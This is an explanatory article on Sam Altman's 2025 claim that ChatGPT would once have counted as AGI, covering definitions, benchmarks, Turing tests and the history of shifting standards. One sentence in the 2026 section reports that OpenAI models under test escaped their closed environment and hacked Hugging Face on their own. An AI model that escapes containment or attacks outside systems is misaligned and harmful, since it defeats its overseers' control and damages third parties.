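# Sam Altman's 2025 claim that today's AI would once have counted as AGI

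## What Altman said at the Snowflake Summit, and what he has said about AGI since

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has said that AGI is its goal since it was founded in late 2015. On 2 June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a business audience in San Francisco that most people would have called the current ChatGPT AGI if they had seen it five years earlier. He added that the definition mostly does not matter. He then named a scientific achievement that he said would count as AGI under any definition.

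Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, identifies one of the first uses of the term "AGI" in a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud. He meant machines at least as complex and fast as the brain that could do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the computer scientists Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss adopted the term in the early 2000s. According to Voss, they meant a system that could reliably do any cognitive task a competent human can. Other researchers have since required AGI to match the best human expert in everything. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".

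A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. A system exactly as good as a competent person at every mental task would be AGI by Voss's definition but not by the charter's, because it would not outperform people. Voss's definition would exclude a system that did most paid work better than people but could not pick up an unfamiliar board game, though that system would meet the charter's wording.

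### The keynote

Snowflake sells cloud software for storing and analysing company data, and the Summit is its yearly gathering for customers. Altman appeared in the opening keynote with Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy. Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction, asked the questions. Altman was on stage for about 15 minutes, according to TechRadar's live blog, *Snowflake Summit 2025* (2025). The blog mentions 5,000 attendees, while Evans (2025), in *Slow-Walking AI Hazardous to CEO Health, Warns OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, puts the audience at about 15,000.

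Altman spent much of the conversation advising companies that buy AI. He told them to stop waiting for the next model and start experimenting, though he said that a year earlier he would have warned a big enterprise that the technology was mostly not ready for production use. He compared working with the AI agents of 2025 (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) to managing junior employees, whose work somebody has to check. He bet that in 2026 agents would begin to help people discover new knowledge, "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways". As agents took on longer and harder work, he expected an AI scientist to arrive "at some point".

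### The answer about AGI

Guo also asked about AGI. Evans, who founded the trade site Cloud Wars, printed the fullest transcription of the reply.

Altman began with the thought experiment of going back exactly five years, to just before OpenAI launched GPT-3, when the world "had not yet seen a good language model". If someone from that time were shown today's ChatGPT, he said, "I think most people would say that's AGI for sure." A language model is a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI opened GPT-3, its large model of 2020, to outside developers on 11 June of that year, so Altman's dating is accurate.

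The ChatGPT Altman had in mind was much more capable than GPT-3. In June 2025 it ran by default on GPT-4o, which handled images and speech as well as text. Paying users could switch to o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

Altman offered no evidence for the claim, which is about how people in 2020 would have reacted to the ChatGPT of 2025, not whether it met the definitions of AGI they held. He did not say whether he thought it was AGI himself, or how long the visitor from 2020 would get to spend with it. Someone who watched a ten-minute demonstration could easily reach a different verdict from someone who spent a month trying to get it to do their job.

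Altman then said that people are great at adjusting their expectations, which he called "a wonderful thing about humanity". By this explanation, ChatGPT had met the old standard for AGI, and people had since raised it.

Altman then said that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because people define the term differently, and the same person often defines it differently on different occasions. More important, he said, progress should continue at the yearly rate seen since 2020 for at least another five years, and probably well beyond. He cared much more about this "long, beautiful, shockingly smooth, exponential arc" than about whether someone declares "the AGI victory" in 2025, 2026 or 2028, or the victory of superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field) in 2028, 2030 or 2032.

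Altman then said that a system would satisfy any test for AGI he could imagine if it could either "autonomously discover new science" or be such a good tool that the world's rate of scientific discovery "quadruples or something like that".

Altman's sentence gives a sufficient condition for being AGI by any standard he can think of, so a system that fails it may still be AGI by some of those standards. A system can meet the condition in either of two ways, but retellings often mention only autonomous discovery and omit the more practical one, quadrupling the world's rate of discovery. A tool that scientists steer at every step could pass by quadrupling the output of science. Conversely, a system could make one small discovery unaided without changing the world's rate of discovery. Altman did not say how big a discovery would have to be, how little human help counts as autonomy, or how to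 measure the world's rate of discovery.

Ramaswamy agreed with Altman and said that asking about AGI is a bit like asking whether a submarine swims: "At one level it's absurd, but of course it does." The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had earlier used the same comparison to dismiss the question of whether machines can think as idle, whereas Ramaswamy answered yes. Ramaswamy also said that anyone in 2025 who could see the systems of 2030 would declare them AGI, and BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reports him adding that people in 2020 would have said the same of 2025. He meant this as support, but it somewhat weakens Altman's point, because if people at any date would call the machines of five years later AGI, the term mostly reflects how surprised they would be.

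According to BigDATAwire, Guo said that today's models had already dealt with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and that by AGI people really mean the moment AI becomes conscious. Altman preferred to talk about superhuman ability. His "platonic ideal" was a very small, very fast model that reasons better than any human, with access to every tool and room for a trillion tokens (word fragments) of background material. He called using such models as databases "sort of ridiculous", since the facts can come from outside the model. A visitor from 2020, by contrast, would probably have noticed first how much ChatGPT seemed to know.

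### What the press made of it

Trade press reports emphasized different parts of the talk. BigDATAwire led with the forecast about agents, and its headline had them driving discovery within a year, without Altman's qualifiers "limited cases" and "small ways". It reported the 2020 claim but left out the two-part test. TechRadar gave the AGI answer three sentences and softened the claim to say that people from five years ago "might believe" AGI had arrived. AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025) presented the pursuit of AGI as a distraction and strengthened the claim, reporting Altman as noting that current systems already exceed what most observers would have considered AGI five years before. This presents a guess about how people would react as a finding about their standards. Evans headed the passage with the thought that AGI "doesn't really matter" and advised executives not to catch "AGI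 fever".

The only openly sceptical coverage was The Register's *Take ChatGPT back to the 2010s and they'd think AGI arrived*, which called the session a "speculative love-in". Guo had asked the two men what they would do with a thousand times more computing power, and the article raised critics' worries about what such an increase would do to the planet. Its headline sets Altman's thought experiment in the 2010s, though he set it in 2020, and its opening line misdates ChatGPT's release to 2020 instead of November 2022.

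Researchers seem to have paid the talk little attention. The closest essay in time, Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025), appeared the next day but was not a reply to it. They argue that AGI is a "vague signifier" whose definitions vary to suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it, and that the term helps technology companies escape accountability while they collect public and private money. Altman agrees that the term has no settled meaning, but he concluded that one should watch the curve of progress instead. Hanna and Bender object to the vagueness because it lets a company promise something nobody can check.

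### Earlier versions of the claim

Altman had used the thought experiment before. In an interview alongside Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, he said that "a lot of people" would have considered systems like GPT-4 or GPT-5 to be AGI ten years ago, and that people now shrug at "a nice little chatbot". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* links this to the "AI effect", the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Altman said, "I think it's great that the goalposts keep getting moved," and added that it made OpenAI work harder.

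The interview is apparently the one from 17 October 2023 that Fortune (2023) also covered. In it, Altman recalled that people in 2014 commonly believed AI would do well at robotic and technical jobs but never be much of a creative thinker. He said he would not have predicted GPT-4 himself.

Altman's claim became stronger between 2023 and 2025. He first said that "a lot of people" ten years earlier would have considered the current technology AGI, and later that "most people" five years earlier would have. Some of that change is reasonable, since the product had improved. His view on defining AGI changed more. In 2023 he thought the technology was getting close enough to OpenAI's idea of AGI that people would have to agree on a definition within a decade, perhaps sooner. By the summer of 2025 he thought the question mostly did not matter.

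In January 2025 Altman wrote, as Goldman reports, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." But in a Bloomberg interview published on 5 January he also called AGI "a very sloppy term". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* (2025) quotes his explanation that OpenAI had drawn up a scale of five levels of AI, and that one could find people who would call each level AGI. He hoped the levels would replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with something more specific.

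### August 2025, and the clause in the Microsoft contract

In early August 2025, as OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman told CNBC's *Squawk Box* that AGI was "not a super useful term". According to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI...* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report, his reason was that rapid progress makes the concept harder to define.

Observers read this as a retreat. Goldman connects it with disappointment over GPT-5, which many people had expected to be a breakthrough. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Goldman he suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid regulation while it kept building more powerful models. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is a drug. Motives are hard to check from outside, but GPT-5 is probably not the whole explanation, because Altman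 had called the term sloppy seven months before that model came out and had dismissed the definition at Snowflake in June.

Another reason to be careful with the term "AGI" in 2025 was financial. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and in return had access to its technology. Under a clause in their agreement, as Goldman describes it, Microsoft's access to future technology would shrink if the board of OpenAI's nonprofit declared that the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. Goldman adds, citing *Wired*, that OpenAI staff debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress might make such a declaration harder. A declaration by the board would therefore have had legal consequences for OpenAI's largest backer at the time Altman told Snowflake's customers that it hardly mattered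 when anyone declared victory.

The two companies then revised the agreement in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. A later revision removed the trigger. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term AGI no longer had a role in the contract.

### From "whooshing by" to "the AGI era"

Late in 2025, after the first of those revisions, Altman proposed on the *Big Technology Podcast* that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes the passage, which is less of an announcement than the headline suggests. He described a "fuzzy period" in which some people think AGI exists already, said "okay, fine, we built AGIs", and acknowledged that it had not changed the world much so far. He also said of AGI that "we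 never defined that", although OpenAI's charter contains a definition.

Altman wanted to define the next term, superintelligence, more clearly than AGI. He proposed defining it as a system that does a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person can, even with AI help. This is a far higher bar than the one he set at Snowflake, and it rises as people with AI assistance get better.

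Altman continued to emphasize scientific discovery. Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reports another interview in which he again called AGI a fuzzy concept with several definitions, and said he cared more that AI had begun to help with novel discoveries. "This is like the thing", he said, though he said this work was only just beginning.

In July 2026, Altman said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold, according to Long Yue's Chinese-language account of the episode, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. On 25 July another podcast, *Relentless*, released an interview in which he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He was speaking days after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, on their own. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO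 Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes rapid and hard to control. Writers on the subject have usually expected the singularity to come after AGI, so Altman's two statements are hard to reconcile.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." In the following hours, reporters differed on how strong the claim was. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Astra "could" mark the arrival of AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it "likely" marks the onset of AGI under the charter's definition. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman said outright that the model qualifies.

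The fuller quotations favour the weaker readings. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reproduces an account by Frederic Lardinois of *The New Stack*, in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, a technology columnist, regarded all this as marketing and thought that, with no contract to prevent it, OpenAI had nothing to lose. He also noted that Brockman and Altman were already describing the launch as a moment people would look back on, whereas the Snowflake thought experiment imagined how people in the past would see today's AI.

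In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said OpenAI had at first expected a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". His interviewer suggested that the missing piece was continuous learning, since a language model does most of its learning in training and afterwards relies on written notes. Brockman considered it a detail whether a system stores its memories in the network itself or on a scratchpad. He cared about whether it behaves as one would expect of "a real AI", learning from its user and adapting.

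This time specialists did respond, and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected responses from Australian researchers. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, in *Scientific American*, described how AGI, a term once confined to technical papers, had slipped in meaning. Altman had moved on to other subjects by then. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, released on 29 October 2026, he discussed mathematical proofs, swarms of agents and the unsolved problem of how to keep superhuman models safely contained.

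## What people around 2020 said would count as AGI

Altman's claim about the visitor from 2020 can mean three things. It may be a guess that people in 2020 would have called ChatGPT "AGI" if they had watched a demonstration. It may mean that ChatGPT met definitions of AGI written down by 2020. Or it may mean that the people watching would have been right to call it AGI.

Nobody can now test what people around 2020 would have said about today's AI. Almost anyone a researcher could recruit has been exposed to chatbots for years, so asking them to imagine their 2020 selves would mostly measure what they think of ChatGPT today. The written definitions are easier to check because they are dated, and some include a scoring rule. Whether people would have been right to call today's AI AGI depends on which definition is correct, and researchers still disagree about that.

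### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that the text has stayed the same since at least March 2019. On the day in 2019 when OpenAI announced its profit-making arm, Brockman and Sutskever published a post, *The OpenAI Mission*, with a slightly looser definition that refers to "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous" ones.

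The ChatGPT of mid-2025 fell well short of this. Some of the best evidence comes from GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that OpenAI released in September 2025. Models had to produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations like those made by professionals in 44 occupations, and experts compared the results with a professional's work without knowing which was which. They rated o3's work as good or better about a third of the time, and GPT-4o's about an eighth of the time. These were single office tasks with full instructions, which are easier than doing the whole job. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, which ChatGPT could not do.

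Later models did much better. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on about 71% of the tasks. But OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* calls odd. Fried reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

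People would have trouble deciding whether a system meets the charter's definition. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the wording contains a value judgement about which work counts as economically valuable. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the same outlet he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but the charter's standard is economically valuable work, not trivial tasks that a child can do.

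### The Turing test

Many people in 2020 would have thought first of the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and has to work out which is which. People often give the pass mark as fooling 30% of judges after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from the test itself.

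*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) reads Turing's proposal as a thought experiment. Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines, partly because he thought experts would explain away the machine's behaviour. He also predicted that people would one day be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Altman's claim resembles that prediction because both are about how ordinary people use a word.

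Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-known Turing tests on language models. In an early version, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), each judge talked to one partner at a time. Judges took the best-prompted GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games, and real people in 66%. Jones and Bergen then switched to the three-way format, which is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a human. They posted those results in March 2025, about two months before Altman's keynote, and published them in a journal in 2026.

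*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Turing test for which researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online survey platform. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a program side by side, and then had to choose the human. The researchers told some models only that they were taking part in a Turing test. They also gave others the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

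With the persona, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% and 38% respectively. Judges picked GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model when Altman spoke, 21% of the time without a persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

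GPT-4o is more capable than ELIZA, so the Turing test must be measuring something besides capability. Judges mostly made small talk and took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

The persona also raises a question about what passed the test. Gonçalves argues that Turing excluded machines built specially to pass and called one kind of rigged training "a gross form of cheating". A persona written by researchers looks at least a little like coaching, though Gonçalves accepts that language models now pass. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass in Finnish, but notes that some other versions of the test have given different results.

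### Chollet's argument about skill and learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, rejected the Turing test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before GPT-3 existed. He called it a "red herring" because it relies on judges who have no clear definition of intelligence to measure it.

Chollet's main argument was that skill at a task does not show general intelligence in a machine the way it does in a person. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and must have used a general ability to learn that would also work on other things. A machine may have reached the same level through a programmer's knowledge of chess or through millions of practice games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already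 knows and how much experience it gets. No single task can demonstrate this, unless the task is to learn many unfamiliar tasks.

In Altman's thought experiment, a visitor who held Chollet's view would have asked how much text ChatGPT had trained on and, after hearing the answer, discounted most of what they had just seen.

Chollet also designed a test of the ability he had in mind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use.

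In December 2024 OpenAI previewed a version of o3 that scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing, above the ARC Prize competition's 85% target. Chollet called it a real breakthrough but wrote that he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. The o3 that ChatGPT users received in April 2025 was a different, cheaper model that scored 53% at its medium setting.

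*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) introduced harder puzzles of the same kind, on which o3 scored 3%. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. Nobody in 2020 could have known about either test, but both aim to measure the ability Chollet described in 2019.

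OpenAI's models have since caught up, though the test conditions helped. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators objected that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored differently on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the test set-up. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results as 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and, on ARC-AGI-3, 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models or 70.3% with the standard one. In 2019 Chollet complained, among other things, that AI systems could not take on new tasks "without significant involvement from human researchers". By that measure the 70.3% is probably the fairer figure.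 It is still far higher than in March 2026, when the leading models scored under 1%.

### Two forecasting questions

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts of future events. On 18 January 2020, the user Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It set four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do. A single system has to do all four and be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or identify objects in a video game while playing it. An early version of the question used these tasks to define "an artificial general intelligence", without the word "weakly". Even then, one forecaster objected that the tasks were quite different from the standard idea of AGI.

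A harder question, about "general" AI, followed later that year. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy from March 2026. Some of the wording must date from after 2020, since it refers to a model car kit from around 2021, so it is weaker evidence of what people thought at the time.

The Turing tests in both questions are much tougher than Jones and Bergen's. The easier question refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, each judge questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes per round, and a program had to fool half the judges. The post describes this as the hardest of the four tasks, because a judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it. The contest ended after 2019, so nobody can win the medal now. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver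 medal* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous".

The table compares models from mid-2025 and December 2026 against all these standards. "No known run" means nobody appears to have published a result under the stated conditions.

| Standard | ChatGPT models of mid-2025 | Best models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Charter (2018):** highly autonomous, better than people at most economically valuable work | Missed | Disputed |
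| **Turing test (1950):** short three-way version | GPT-4.5 passed with a persona (73%) and failed without one (36%) | No known run with the newest models; GPT-5 passed with a persona (59%, 15 minutes) |
| **ARC-AGI-1 (2019)** | Released o3: 53%, below the 85% target | Above 90% since December 2025 |
| **ARC-AGI-2 (2025)** | o3: 3% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% |
| **ARC-AGI-3 (2026)** | Did not exist | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% (adapted set-up), 70.3% (standard) |
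| **Metaculus, "weakly general" (2020):** Turing test at Loebner silver level | No known run | No known run |
| 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun) | GPT-4 had reached 87.5% in 2023 | Very probably met |
| 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SATs in the training data | Score met; outsiders cannot check the training data | The same |
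| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | No known run | No known run |
| **Metaculus, "general" (2020, later revised):** two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine | No known run | No known run |
| Assemble a complex model car from written instructions, using robotics | No known run | No known run |
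| 90% average on a large set of exam questions in many subjects | o3 passed in OpenAI's own tests | Met |
| 90% at the first attempt on interview-level programming problems | No known run; labs had moved to other coding tests | No known run |

The ChatGPT models of mid-2025 met one of the standards on record by 2020, the short Turing test, but only with a script from researchers. They missed the charter's definition and the ARC target. They did well on the written exams in the Metaculus lists, but nobody had tried most of the other items. As a statement about written definitions, Altman's claim is mostly false for June 2025, though it would be much easier to defend for the models of December 2026.

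Forecasts from the time give Altman's claim more support. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that in early 2020 Metaculus users expected a system to meet the "weakly general" criteria around 2050. Only about 20 people had made forecasts, but they thought about AI more than most. They would have been amazed that a program in 2025 could read a maths exam from a picture and explain its answers.

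By early 2023 the forecast had moved to January 2026. The question was still open later in 2026, when the Metaculus estimate was September 2027. Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was also still open in November 2026, with an estimate of April 2030.

### How people reacted to GPT-3

The closest thing to Altman's experiment happened in the summer of 2020, when people who had never used a good language model tried GPT-3. Many were astonished, but Altman thought they were overreacting. "The GPT-3 hype is way too much," he wrote on Twitter on 19 July, adding that the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes.

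The programmer Kevin Lacker had found some of these that month, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. GPT-3 answered ordinary factual questions well, but it answered "two" when Lacker asked how many eyes his foot had.

On 30 July the philosophy site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of short essays edited by Annette Zimmermann. David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence". He thought it was closer to passing the Turing test than any earlier system, though not necessarily close. Shannon Vallor, by contrast, argued that no isolated piece of clever behaviour can show understanding, because understanding is a labour sustained over time. That autumn Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, in *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences*, dismissed the idea that GPT-3 was the beginning of general AI as "merely uninformed science fiction".

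Altman and Lacker complained about errors that ChatGPT made far less often by 2025. Someone who doubted GPT-3 because it got the number of eyes on a foot wrong might well have changed their mind. Vallor's objection would still have applied to a much better chatbot, because it was about what a conversation can show at all. If Chalmers saw hints of general intelligence in GPT-3, he and many others would likely have seen much more than hints in o3. Specialists would probably have disagreed, and people with no prior opinion would have been easier to impress.

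Most people in 2020 had no definition of AGI in mind, and many had never heard the term. They would probably have given very different answers about what counts as AGI depending on whether someone explained it to them as "a computer you can talk to about anything" or "a system that can do most people's jobs."

### Would the first impression have lasted?

One objection to Altman's claim is that a visitor from 2020 would have changed their mind after a week of seeing ChatGPT invent facts, lose track of long projects and fail to learn a job the way a new colleague does.

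A little evidence suggests that experience makes people harder to fool. In their 2023 study, Jones and Bergen found that judges who had played more games, or knew more about language models, were better at spotting the machine. This is only a correlation, and spotting a machine is a different task from judging how intelligent it is. Extra time alone seems to make little difference, though nobody has tested conversations as long as a week. When the researchers later gave 205 new participants fifteen minutes instead of five, judges still picked LLaMa as the human 56% of the time, the same rate as before, according to Dolan.

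Altman can fairly be read as claiming only that people would *say* ChatGPT was AGI, and they could mean it even if they later changed their minds. But people have also credited much simpler programs with understanding because the programs talked like a person (the ELIZA effect), so people's first judgment is weak evidence about the machine.

The reply also undermines Altman's suggestion that people have since raised their standard. If the visitor would have withdrawn the verdict after a week of use, they might have kept the same standard and learned that ChatGPT didn't meet it.

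## How standards for machine intelligence shift: the history and the experiments

Altman said people had adjusted their expectations, and so don't call ChatGPT AGI. AI researchers have made a similar complaint about their critics for more than fifty years. In the pattern they call the AI effect, people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Psychologists have recently looked for related effects in experiments. But people sometimes drop a test for a good reason, because a machine has passed it without the ability they thought the test required.

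### Where the idea comes from

Turing described part of the psychology behind these shifting standards in a 1948 report, two years before he proposed his test. He wrote that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He thought we feel little temptation to see it in behaviour we can explain and predict. So two people could disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had worked out its rules.

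Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler put the point more bluntly: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the saying famous in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, but people usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler corrected the wording in *CV*, a page on his website. His version is about intelligence itself rather than the research field. He thought many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence.

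What people call AI has shifted too. Pamela McCorduck, in her history *Machines Who Think*, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. A column in *Prospect* gives the example of handwriting recognition and quotes the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said in 2002 that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". Some of this is harmless relabelling, since a bank that calls its software "fraud detection" instead of "AI" isn't taking a position on what intelligence is.

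*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on wounded pride. Intelligence tests of the 1930s gave arithmetic a prominent place, and later testers downgraded it as calculating machines spread. By this account, people use "intelligence" to mean something exceptional, and a skill stops being exceptional when a machine puts it within everyone's reach. If that is right, ChatGPT's standing had fallen by 2025 partly because hundreds of millions of people had it on their phones, whereas a visitor from 2020 would have seen it as rare.

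### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Turing was at first happy to use chess as a test of machine intelligence. He wrote in 1948 that playing against a chess machine gives a feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive". But in 1949, according to Gonçalves, his critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules, and demanded that a machine master language. Turing built his 1950 test around conversation partly to answer them.

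Others believed for longer that playing chess well required general intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

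In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table". Hofstadter instead told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought," and said he now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. In 2010 Kasparov wrote that the computer had been intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

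Deep Blue, which could only play chess, searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Kasparov's change of mind fits Turing's remark that we are less inclined to see intelligence in behaviour we can explain, but he had also lost to the machine in the meantime, which may have changed his view too.

In 1997, the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) adds that the human brain is also a product of brute force, since evolution tried an enormous number of designs. Both are fair replies to the objection that searching millions of positions isn't thinking. Neither makes chess a good test of general intelligence, because people had valued chess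 skill as a sign of other abilities, and Deep Blue had none of them.

### What the experiments measured

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, became interested in the AI effect when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was beating the world's best players. They noticed that people discussing the news tended to bring up what AI still couldn't do. In 2023 they published five studies, with 5,111 participants, to test whether news of AI's progress changes what people consider essential to being human.

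*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how Santoro and Monin listed 20 attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for ten of them, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and large for the other ten, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.

About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the ten distinctively human attributes. After further studies, Santoro and Monin concluded that the result wasn't explained by thinking about any non-human thing in human terms, or by participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The ratings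 also rose in a version where they told people only that AI was improving.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade logic, language and the other attributes shared with AI. That didn't happen, as they also report in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Participants instead gave more weight to other attributes. Santoro and Monin named their finding "the AI Effect", but it differs from Tesler's complaint, which was about downgrading.

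Santoro and Monin also measured ideas about human nature and didn't ask participants whether any machine was intelligent or was AGI. Someone could decide that love is central to being human and still call a chatbot AGI. They collected the data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day would react the same way.

*AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when autonomous agents show social and emotional skills, people attribute a humanlike mind to them and then rate actual people as less human. The effect was weaker when the agents had abilities incompatible with being human.

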